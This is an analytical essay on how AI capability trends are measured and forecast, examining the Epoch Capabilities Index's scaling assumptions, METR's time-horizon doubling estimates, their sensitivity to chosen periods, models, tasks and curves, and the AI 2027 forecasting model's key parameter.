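*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the ECI's single capability with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. The ECI's single score hides differences between them. AI models have passed every human comparison group on the scientific axis, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence, where models would pass the top groups in 2027 and 2028 if a straight-line trend held.

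Those dates are fragile because in four of ten runs, the fit settled on a second solution that placed the human groups slightly differently, which moved the dates by anywhere from a few months to years. A richer description of capability requires estimating more from the same sparse data, which here didn't determine a single solution.

### Straight on one scale, curved on another

Even with a fixed list of benchmarks, an analyst has to decide whether equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of progress. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the ECI linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, for instance, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

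The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. The table below shows an imaginary series of AI models that gains 7 points every six months. The time horizon starts at an arbitrary 20 minutes and doubles every 5 points. The last column applies the ECI formula to ARC-AGI, with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21.

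| Months | ECI | Time horizon | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132 | 20 minutes | 6% |
| 6 | 139 | 53 minutes | 21% |
| 12 | 146 | 2.3 hours | 53% |
| 18 | 153 | 6.1 hours | 83% |
| 24 | 160 | 16 hours | 96% |

Progress is steady in the ECI column. The time horizon accelerates sharply, gaining 33 minutes in the first six months and ten hours in the last six, although its trend is a straight line on METR's logarithmic axis. The ARC-AGI score speeds up and then slows down. All three columns put the AI models in the same order and describe the same progress.

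Rescaling can also remove an acceleration. Epoch AI compares reasoning models, which gained 14 points a year, with non-reasoning models, which gained 6. The non-reasoning records run from 126 to 138 points and the reasoning records from 137 to 162, so the two ranges barely overlap. If a point above 137 represented only 6/14 as much progress as a point below it, both groups would have improved at the same speed, and the models would still rank in the same order.

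There is no obvious reason to rescale the index that way, but "capability" has no natural unit that would rule it out. Counting each kilometre after the tenth as 430 metres, by contrast, would be wrong because the metre is a fixed unit of distance.

People's impressions don't clearly support the ECI's units either. Ho and colleagues note that many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the later step is larger on their scale, at about 1.0 unit compared with 0.6. They suggest that more notable releases came between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which would have made the total gain harder to notice, and that the scores of early AI models are less reliable. Those explanations are plausible, but we can't say that an index measures impressiveness if we discount people's impressions whenever they disagree with it.

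### Where the ECI's equal steps come from

The equal steps come from the S-curve. Suppose *g* is any function that always increases, and every capability *C* becomes *C*′ = *g*(*C*). An analyst can undo the change inside the formula:

score = σ(α(*g*⁻¹(*C*′) − *D*))

The old and new scales predict the same scores and differ only in the shape of the curves, so benchmark results can't be used to choose between them. The ECI avoids this ambiguity by requiring every benchmark to have the same logistic shape, apart from its position and steepness. *g* must then be a straight line, and the steps are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. Without that requirement, the scores alone establish little more than the order of the AI models.

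Real benchmarks have score curves of different shapes. Guessing scores about 25% on a four-option quiz, and faulty questions can keep the best possible score below 100%. A benchmark with easy and very hard questions but few in between will have a flat stretch in the middle of its curve, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks.

The data don't clearly favor the S-curve. Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well in cross-validation. But the two shapes imply different amounts of progress. Going from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60% if the straight line is right, but exactly twice as much if the S-curve is.

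A better argument for the ECI's scale is that it agrees with a measure built in another way. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks they could check. On that relationship, a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to the time horizon doubling about every four months. But unless each doubling is an equal amount of progress, this agreement doesn't show that ECI steps are equal. Someone who measures progress in hours of human work would not count the doublings as equal.

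Some comparisons stay the same under any rescaling because they use only the order of the AI models. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI took 11 months to go from its first model above Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Google took 14 months to go from its first model above Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its first above GPT-5. Stretching part of the scale can't change which company was faster, but using different benchmarks could.

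Testing whether the record accelerated requires a different kind of comparison. The record passes each level only once, so an analyst can't time it over the same stretch of the scale in 2023 and again in 2025. The analyst has to compare a lower stretch with a higher one and assume that a unit is the same size in both.

### Two refits that would help

Refitting the index with several other curves would show whether the growth rate and the 2024 acceleration change. Ho and colleagues compared the straight line with the S-curve, but they reported only how well each predicts scores.

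The other check would score each AI model only on benchmarks that are older than it is. Designers try to make benchmarks difficult but not impossible for current AI models, so the tests change along with the models. Of the 39 benchmarks Ho and colleagues list, 22 came out in April 2024 or later, and only one, GPQA Diamond, came out from January 2023 through March 2024. April 2024 is also the date of the acceleration they found.

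Many of the newer benchmarks test coding, mathematics or multi-step tasks, which are strengths of reasoning models. Part of the acceleration could therefore come from a change in what the index measures. The timing doesn't prove this, since better AI models would have made harder benchmarks necessary anyway. The change might even be an improvement, if these tasks are closer to what people now want AI to do.

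Many older benchmarks are nearly saturated, so using only older benchmarks would leave some recent AI models with fewer than four informative scores. Older questions have also had more time to leak into training data. A slower trend could then mean either that designers had favoured the newer AI models or that the old tests could no longer measure improvement. A variant that keeps more data would let a benchmark's slope differ between AI models released before it and those released after it.

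Both checks would be more informative if the acceleration disappeared than if it survived. If it disappeared under another curve that fits equally well, it would be hard to defend. If it survived, all the benchmarks might still share a distortion that grows with difficulty, and changing the curve in the same way for every benchmark wouldn't reveal it. That result would at least rule out the simplest objection. The acceleration seems more likely than not to survive a change of curve, because most reasonable curves rise similarly through the middle.

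As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published either check for the ECI's growth rate or acceleration. Ho and colleagues have published their code, and their original fit takes a few seconds, so computing time is not the obstacle to the first check.

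## Choosing AI models and a period

In METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to the date when it reaches a 50% time horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours. They then tested how far that date would move if the data or the method were slightly different.

### The date of a one-month horizon

They tested one source of uncertainty at a time. For each, they made 10,000 random changes and plotted the resulting dates as a row in a chart. For three of the rows, they bootstrapped the tasks, the attempts at each task, or the AI models. For another, they multiplied every task's length by a random factor, based on how much human times vary. The row for the method covers ten combinations of whether large task families get less weight and the strength of the penalty on the success curve. They also fitted a trend to only the AI models of 2024 and 2025.

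The central estimate is mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The paper gives the interval's end as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another, but mid-2030 fits the stated width better. If progress instead follows the 2024–2025 trend, half the probability falls in late 2026 and 2027. Kwa and colleagues have little confidence in this second forecast because it rests on only seven frontier AI models.

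The choice of period therefore moves the date by roughly the full width of the 80% interval. The date is so sensitive because any change in the doubling time applies to every doubling still to come. From o3's horizon of 110 minutes, one month is

log₂(10,020/110) = 6.5

doublings away. That takes 3.7 years at 207 days per doubling, but 2.5 years at the 143 days that METR found for the AI models of 2024.

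The chart crosses only two choices about method, weighting and penalty, which give ten combinations. An appendix covers other choices separately, including using different curves, taking the fastest or slowest human time for each task, leaving out the eight-hour machine-learning problems, and giving partial credit. Kwa and colleagues describe their results as largely robust to these changes, though they ran the checks on a slightly different version of the analysis. Partial credit raises the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about one hour to nearly two. It probably also makes the trend too steep, because longer tasks more often have graded scores.

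One check in the appendix replaces release dates with estimated training dates. If every developer waits equally long between training and release, all the dates shift earlier by the same amount and the slope stays the same. If, hypothetically, the wait had shrunk from a year to three months since 2019, the same growth would have taken nine months longer, and the doubling time would rise from 207 days to about 232.

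### Why the period can't change by itself

In METR's project, Kwa and colleagues first measured nine AI models from 2023 and 2024, using only tasks of a minute or longer. The horizon doubled about every six months, or about every three months without the two models from 2023. The researchers didn't trust either figure as a basis for forecasts. They wrote 66 very short tasks so they could also measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which extended the series back to 2019.

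The paper contains four doubling times from these different stages:

| AI models released | Tasks | Number of AI models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | All 170 | 12 | 207 days |
| 2023–2025 | A minute or longer | 11 | 172 days |
| 2024 | All 170 | Not stated | 143 days |
| 2024 | A minute or longer | 7 | About 3 months |

The first two rows differ in their tasks and number of AI models as well as their periods, so they don't show the effect of the period alone. An analyst can't fill in the missing combination, a trend from 2019 without the short tasks, because GPT-3 failed every task of a minute or longer and GPT-3.5 succeeded on about 1% of them, which leaves nothing to fit a success curve to. Three starting years and two sets of tasks therefore give five usable specifications instead of six.

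The difference between doubling times of 207 and 172 days is within the margin of error. Kwa and colleagues also found that the shorter series predicts the longer one. A rough way to check this is to extrapolate back four years from GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, at 172 days per doubling. This gives 0.8 seconds for GPT-2, compared with the 2 seconds METR measured.

The figures for 2024 alone are harder to reconcile. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 185 days for 2024, 135 days for 2025 and 210 days historically. Comparing GPT-4 1106, the record holder at the start of 2024, with o1, the record holder at the end, gives a similar figure for that year, about 180 days. A line through only the 2024 releases rises faster because it starts from Claude 3 Opus, which is weaker than GPT-4 1106. Progress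 in 2025 sped up, hardly changed or slowed down, depending on whether one uses a 2024 doubling time of 185 days, 143 days or three months.

There is another reason to be careful with 2024. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew from 6.4 to 39 minutes, and 85% of the doublings in that growth lie below 30 minutes, in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI models. Only a third of the doublings from GPT-2 to o3 fall in that range.

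### The January 2026 update

METR published a cleaner comparison with its revised task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. Within each column of this table, the tasks stay the same and only the starting year changes. The exception is the three AI models from before 2023, for which METR had to reuse the old horizons. The last column converts a doubling time of *d* days into a yearly growth factor, 2^(365/*d*).

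| AI models since | Doubling time, 170 old tasks (95% interval) | Doubling time, 228 new tasks (95% interval) | Growth per year, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold, 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 4.6-fold, 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold, 17-fold |

Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 roughly halves the doubling time on either set of tasks. The change looks larger when expressed as growth per year. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* describes growth as "Now 10x/Year" in its headline, while METR's old estimate implies about 3.3-fold growth per year. Tenfold growth requires a doubling every 110 days, and none of the fits starting in 2019 or 2023 shows that rate.

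METR describes the fall in doubling time from 165 to 131 days as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time is 20% shorter, but the number of doublings per year rises by 26%. The intervals around the two estimates overlap a good deal, though METR points out that they describe how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. The old and new suites share most of their tasks, so the difference is less likely to be chance than the overlap suggests.

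These figures also predate METR's March 2026 correction to its success curves. The largest cut the correction caused was 20%. A cut of that size at the end of the series removes about a third of a doubling from the roughly six since 2023, so the two shorter doubling times in the right-hand column should rise by about 5%.

Claude Opus 4.6, released soon after the update, provides a rough test of the three periods. In January 2026, Cotra noted that the trend since 2019 implied a record horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and forecast 24 hours to allow for a faster recent pace. In February, METR estimated the new model's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for Claude Opus 4.5. On the new tasks, that increase should have taken about eight months at the pace since 2019, five and a half at the pace since 2023 and just under four at the pace since 2024, but the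 two models were released only two and a half months apart. This is weak evidence for the faster trends, because the 12-hour estimate depends heavily on a few long tasks.

### Which AI models to plot

Leaving out one AI model changes the slope of a least-squares line by approximately

−(*t* − *t̄*)*e* / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

where *t* is the model's release date, *t̄* is the average date and *e* is how far the model lies above the line. A weak model from early in the period makes the line steeper, and one from late in the period makes it flatter. A weak model from the middle lowers the whole line and hardly changes its slope.

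A fit to record-setting models gives the same growth rate as a fit to all releases if the weaker models stay equally far behind throughout. If they fall further behind, the fit to all releases shows slower growth. Suppose the record doubles every six months for three years, or six times in total. If the other developers start level with the record and end a year behind it, their results double only four times, or once every nine months.

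Mixing the two rules is worse than choosing either. An evaluator who begins with flagship models and later adds cheaper ones will measure a slowdown even if every developer keeps improving at the same rate. METR's list broadened in this way in 2025, when METR added AI models from DeepSeek and Qwen, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. The January 2026 revision shifted the list toward records, which made up 17 of the 33 AI models before it and 11 of the 14 after it.

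One can test how much the rule matters by refitting the trend to the horizons METR published in the paper and the January update for its original tasks. These horizons cover 17 AI models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

| | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 166 days (13 AI models) | 131 days (11) |
| All 17 AI models, or those from 2024 on | 162 days (17) | 130 days (15) |

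The record rule changes the doubling time by at most four days, compared with more than 30 for the starting year. The rule's effect is small partly because its exclusions offset each other. Dropping Claude 3 Opus, an early model well below the trend line, lengthens the doubling time from 162 days to 169. Also dropping Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, which came late and narrowly missed the record, shortens it to 166. Adding DeepSeek V3, at 18.5 minutes, changes the estimate by less than a day because the model came out near the middle of the period.

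Nearly all of the 17 AI models are well-known releases from leading laboratories, so the second row is weak evidence about the typical release. The printed horizons also leave out at least one record, o1-preview. For the period since 2023, the fit to records still matches METR's 165 days almost exactly. For the period since 2024, it gives 131 days, while METR reports 109. METR gives no interval for the 109-day figure and doesn't list the AI models behind it, so it may have used a different selection or weighting. The 22-day gap is larger than any difference the record rule makes, and it affects the figure most likely to make headlines.

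### Does the selection produce the straight line?

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, argues that METR's trend is close to a tautology. METR adds AI models when it expects them to advance the frontier, and developers train their models for the kinds of tasks METR uses. Under those conditions, the post argues, fitting a logistic success curve will produce another point on the trend line from almost any new success. As evidence, the post estimates horizons from each AI model's overall accuracy, ignoring which tasks it solved, and gets the same straight trend.

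In the comments, a METR employee and another reader replaced the success curve with quite different methods and still found exponential growth, so the curve was not responsible for it. The post's author largely accepted this. The METR employee offered a simpler explanation: the tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, and AI models' overall scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. METR chose how to space the tasks, but it did not choose the steady rise in scores. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the formula can't arrange the horizons in a line over time.

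When choosing AI models to test, METR says it gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. Its policy is to publish any estimate it can stand behind once the model is public. Almost half of the 33 AI models did not set a record, so METR either didn't select only for strength or often misjudged which models would be strong. Among the 17 AI models since 2023, the R² is 0.93 for all of them and 0.94 for the records. Fitting only the records can make a trend look straighter, because a record can never go down, but the effect here is small.

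METR's way of choosing AI models also left a slow stretch visible, so it doesn't guarantee a steady line. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4o in May 2024, the record rose only from 5.4 to 9.2 minutes, a pace of about one doubling every 18 months. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled about every 112 days. An R² of 0.93 therefore doesn't show that the pace was constant.

The objection about tasks is stronger. According to the post, only 14 tasks take people between one and four hours, the range that the record horizon was in for most of 2025. Many of them are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, and OpenAI has said that it specifically trains its coding models for those subjects. Improving on just one or two of these tasks would noticeably lengthen a developer's horizon. Choosing different AI models can't correct for this, because the leading developers share the same priorities.

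### Only private tasks

AI models may also have seen some of the tasks in training. Newer models have had more opportunity to see them, which would make the trend too steep. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) tested this by reproducing the headline result and then changing the set of tasks.

abstractapplic first dropped every task whose length METR had estimated without a successful timed attempt. He distrusted these estimates, partly because METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of the contributed task and 10 hours for the hard version. Dropping the tasks made almost no difference. The trend still reached month-long tasks before 2030, or by 2028 if it started with GPT-4o.

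Then abstractapplic kept only the tasks METR had marked as fully private, and the date moved to mid-2039. As Megan Kinniment of METR suspected, the filter had a side effect. It had removed all the tasks under a minute, although METR had written those itself and never published them. Without them, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had no measurable horizon and dropped out, so the trend began in 2023. With the short tasks restored, and a month counted as 167 working hours instead of 730 clock hours, the date became mid-2030. Starting the trend with GPT-4o gave mid-2029.

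Thomas Kwa ran the same check with METR's own code and got a doubling time of roughly eight months, with wide error bars. He attributed the poor result from the version without short tasks to having fewer tasks and a shorter period. Keeping 32 of the 170 tasks widens the error bars by a factor of about √(170/32) = 2.3. Losing the early AI models cuts the period to a third of its length, which triples the uncertainty in the slope. Together, these two effects make the error bars 6.9 times as wide.

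When Kwa also removed the eight-hour machine-learning problems, the program failed with errors because AI models did better on longer tasks in some of the resampled data. He suppressed the errors and fitted the 2024–2025 trend. The 80% interval for the date of a one-month horizon ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

A doubling time of eight months instead of seven is consistent with leaked tasks having made the trend slightly too steep, but noise could easily produce the same difference. With so few private tasks, the check can rule out an effect large enough to have created the whole trend, but little else. The 2039 and 2047 dates come from removing most of the data needed to estimate the trend, but in a specification curve they would look like evidence that the trend is fragile. An analyst who includes a private-only option should keep METR's own short tasks in it and discard any combination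 that leaves the older AI models without a horizon.

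## Choosing a curve and projecting it forward

The dates in the previous section, from METR's mid-2029 to the outlying 2047, all come from extending a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the time horizons. Fitting a different curve to the same points can give very different dates.

Take three invented curves that all start at a horizon of one minute. The exponential doubles every six months. The S-curve sets out at the same pace but can never exceed 40 hours. The accelerating curve starts a little slower and speeds up every year. With *t* in years and the horizon in minutes, they are:

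- exponential: *E* = 4ᵗ
- S-curve: *E* / (1 + *E*/2,400)
- accelerating: 2^(1.7*t* + 0.075*t*²)

| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 1 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 16 minutes | 16 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 3 | 62 minutes | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 4 | 3.9 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 6 | 25 hours | 68 hours | 127 hours |
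| 8 | 39 hours | 1,092 hours | 5,765 hours |

Through year 4, the three curves differ from one another by less than a quarter, while METR's error bars for a single AI model have usually extended a factor of two in each direction. For each curve, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the first five rows has an R² above 0.99. By year 8, the horizon is about a working week on the S-curve, half a working year on the exponential and almost three working years on the accelerating curve.

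The S-curve shows so little sign of its ceiling early on because the ceiling affects it only through the term *E*/2,400, which stays small until the horizon is a sizeable fraction of the ceiling. In year 4, the term lowers the horizon by only 10%.

### METR's case for the exponential

Kwa and colleagues chose the exponential because it fits very well with only two parameters. Its R² was at least 0.96 in every version of the data and method they used. Linear growth, where the horizon gains the same number of minutes every year, fit badly, and so did hyperbolic growth, where it reaches infinity on a fixed date. With only 12 frontier AI models to fit, they thought a curve with more parameters would probably follow the noise and predict worse.

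They considered one such curve, the double exponential:

log *h* = *a* + *b*·e^(*c*(*t* + *d*))

When *c* is small, this curve is almost a straight line, so it can always fit at least as well as the exponential and usually fits slightly better. It has only three independent parameters, not four, because *b*·e^(*c*(*t* + *d*)) equals (*b*·e^(*cd*))·e^(*ct*), so changing *d* only rescales *b*. They rejected the S-curve because its early part looks like an exponential, and nobody can estimate its ceiling from data that show no sign of levelling off.

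These are good reasons to describe 2019 to 2025 with an exponential, but weaker reasons to extend it to 2030. Using few parameters protects against fitting noise, but the trend may not keep following a simple curve. As the invented curves show, models that fit past data with a high R² can predict very different futures.

Kwa and colleagues give an interval for the date when AI reaches a one-month time horizon, but it doesn't account for future changes in the trend. They say that most of their uncertainty comes from such changes and from doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work. Limits on computing power could slow the trend, and AI models that do AI research could speed it up. They also point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can would have an infinite time horizon. If anyone ever builds one, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential.

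### Four trajectories for the same results

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested how well the data can identify the trend's shape. Moss estimated everything together in one Bayesian fit, so uncertainty about the AI models' abilities carries over into the trend. METR instead fits a line to horizons it has already estimated. Moss's fit uses item response theory, like the second fit by Nguyen and Fithian, but assumes that average task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Ability follows a curve over time, though each AI model can be above or below it.

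Moss fitted four curves to results from METR's enlarged task suite, which covered AI models up to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The dates are for a 50% horizon, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Curve for ability | Growth of the horizon | Parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
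| Power law | Faster than exponential, as fitted | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | Levels off | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has used it for an AI that could automate coding. The linear and quadratic curves give projected dates 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon.

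The four curves fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differ by at most about six points, and their predicted success rates are almost equally accurate. But this kind of score normally leaves out one result at a time, and the AI model's other results already show how able it is, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction. Leaving out the newest AI models entirely would be a much harder test of the curves.

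Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The estimated date barely differed from the assumption used in the fit, so the data contained almost no information about it.

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019, and that only the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period well. Moss then added the older AI models. The scores came out even closer, within about three points, but the trend now had a visible bend that no single smooth curve handles well. (The intervals in the table are also too narrow, as Moss says, because the fit treats the human times as exactly known.)

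Moss's dates are hard to compare with METR's because Moss probably counts a month as 730 clock hours, while METR counts it as 167 working hours. The linear curve doubles every 4.3 months. If it started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours in November 2025, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027, a year earlier than Moss's date. The longer month adds 2.1 doublings, or nine months, which is almost as much as the difference between the linear and quadratic curves.

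On that reading, a rough interpolation puts the horizon in November 2026 at about 20 hours on the linear curve and about 40 on the quadratic. The one-work-week horizon that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra is closer to the quadratic. This is only weak evidence for acceleration, because Astra is one of the strongest models available, while Moss's curves pass through the middle of the models in the data, and because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

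### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

Moss also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. This claim depends on what "80%" refers to. A *typical* 80% horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. A *marginal* 80% horizon is the length at which the model succeeds on 80% of all tasks of that length, including the unusually easy and hard ones.

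Suppose an AI model has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of average difficulty, 98% on an easy one and 25% on a hard one. Its average over the three is 68%, because the easy task can add at most 20 points to the average task's 80%, while the hard one can subtract far more. The model therefore reaches a marginal success rate of 80%, averaged over difficulty, only on shorter tasks. At 50% there is no such gap, because the same spread in difficulty gives chances of 92%, 50% and 8%, which average 50%.

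In Moss's fit, tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard for AI models as a task 4.7 times longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fit gives a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR had reported 15 minutes, which Moss took to be a typical horizon.

The METR researcher disagreed because METR fits its success curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, including the hard ones, and never calculates an average difficulty. Variation in difficulty makes the curve shallower, which shortens the 80% horizon, so METR's figure should be close to the marginal one. For what seems to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's fit gave a typical horizon of 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of 5 minutes.

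A statistician who works with METR agreed, and had built another Bayesian fit using the marginal definition. Its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were many times shorter than METR's. The two fits probably differ because of how they treat tasks that nobody had successfully completed under timed conditions. Moss included METR's guesses for these tasks when measuring the spread in difficulty, so errors in the guesses look like real differences in difficulty. The statistician handled those tasks separately.

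Moss conceded that METR's horizons aren't typical ones, but maintained that they don't match the marginal definition either, because METR never explicitly averages over the spread. Two careful analysts used the same definition, and one got a higher figure than METR while the other got a lower one. The 80% horizons are therefore quite uncertain, but the exchange doesn't support the claim that they are ten times too long.

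The definition affects dates less than one might expect. Switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays the one-month horizon at 80% by 20 months on the linear curve and 11 on the quadratic. Under the marginal definition, switching from the linear curve to the quadratic moves the date of the 125-year horizon by 44 months.

### An S-curve tested by later AI models

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued for an S-curve. They fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting AI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Its inflection point, where growth starts slowing down, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had argued that any such point was far in the future.

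An S-curve of this type is exactly halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. METR measured horizons of 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released that August, so an inflection point around those dates implies a ceiling of around four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 already had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, though its interval began at 1 hour 49 minutes. In February 2026, the month the paper came out, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours. Even the low end of that interval is above the ceiling, which rules out the single S-curve.

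The curve fit the earlier data well partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured the error. They minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR uses logarithms. A 10% error on GPT-5's horizon is about 14 minutes, which counts about as much as overstating GPT-2's two-second horizon 400-fold. The older AI models therefore hardly influenced the curve. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues call such comparisons unfair because the fits minimise different errors.

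Their main proposal has two S-curves, one for base models and one for the reasoning that developers have added since late 2024:

*h* = γ₁·*b*(*t*)·(1 + γ₂·*r*(*t*))

Here *b* is the quality of the base model and *r* is the quality of its reasoning, which counts only for AI models trained to reason. The two are multiplied, so one can sustain growth while the other levels off. In the fit, the base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

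To support this, Ge and colleagues proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last one has levelled off. But on a logarithmic scale, that growth can only slow down, because the growth rate of each S-curve σ(*x*) is 1 − σ(*x*), which falls as *x* increases, and the product's growth rate is the sum of these. Such a product therefore can't match the shortening of METR's doubling times since 2024. The formula Ge and colleagues fitted can produce a speed-up, because the 1 in the brackets lets reasoning start from almost nothing, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

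Extending METR's old seven-month doubling trend from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about seven hours in early July 2026. Under the two-part curve, both S-curves are at least halfway to their ceilings by then, so each can at most double the horizon again, which limits it to about 28 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is about 40 hours, and according to Faisal the doubling time is now around 3.6 months, so the predicted slowdown has not appeared.

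The exact margin is unclear because those figures come from press reports and are based on a changed set of tasks. The direction is much clearer, since Opus 4.6 was above both the S-curve and the seven-month exponential well before the two were supposed to diverge.

Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They also noted that they had judged every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their own curve had more parameters. The slowdown they project assumes no further breakthrough as large as reasoning. That makes the projection hard to refute, because anyone can call the advances of 2026 a breakthrough after the fact.

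The failure of these two curves doesn't rule out a higher ceiling either. An S-curve that levels off at 4,000 hours would still look exponential today. Progress could also level off first on work that METR's horizon doesn't cover. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

### One parameter, 22 years

Forecasting models can be even more sensitive to the shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, alongside a quantitative model of when an AI could replace the best human coders. The model and its successors include a parameter for how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. In a January 2026 note, METR pointed out that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date of the first "Automated Coder" to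 anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data for estimating it.

If the first doubling takes time *T* and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take

*T*(1 − *d*ⁿ)/(1 − *d*)

Twenty doublings turn 15 minutes into about 130 working years. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, they take:

| *d* | Each doubling | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
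| 0.9 | 10% shorter than the last | 3.3 years |
| 1 | The same length | 7.5 years |
| 1.1 | 10% longer than the last | 21.5 years |

(The newer versions apply *d* to the computing power and better algorithms that a doubling requires, not directly to time, but the arithmetic is the same.)

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the *AI 2027* model. The model's original version gave a weight of about 45% to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes *d* = 0.9 times as long as the one before, and it treated that value as certain. When *d* is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, *T*/(1 − *d*), where *T* is the length of the first doubling. Here that time is 45 months. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so the curve would reach an infinite horizon on the same day whether it started at 15 nanoseconds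 or 15 minutes.

titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it didn't reproduce METR's past horizons. It implied that in 2022 AI research had been moving at only 60% of its speed without AI assistance, which makes no sense. The critique then fitted two accelerating curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 points. Both fit closely, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other had reached only a few months. Six curves that someone could defend put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never. titotal endorsed none of them.

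The AI Futures Project accepted part of this and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Running the model backwards had exposed a coding error, and correcting it delayed the median date for superhuman coders by nine months. All the changes, including another critic's corrections and some of the project's own improvements, moved the median under forecaster Eli Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

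The group defended its case for an accelerating curve and said it should have given acceleration a probability above 45%. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if a finite amount of progress can produce one, growth has to outpace an exponential. The group also expects planning and correcting mistakes to matter more as tasks get longer, and these skills to carry over from one long task to another. On the 15-nanosecond starting horizon, it replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is.

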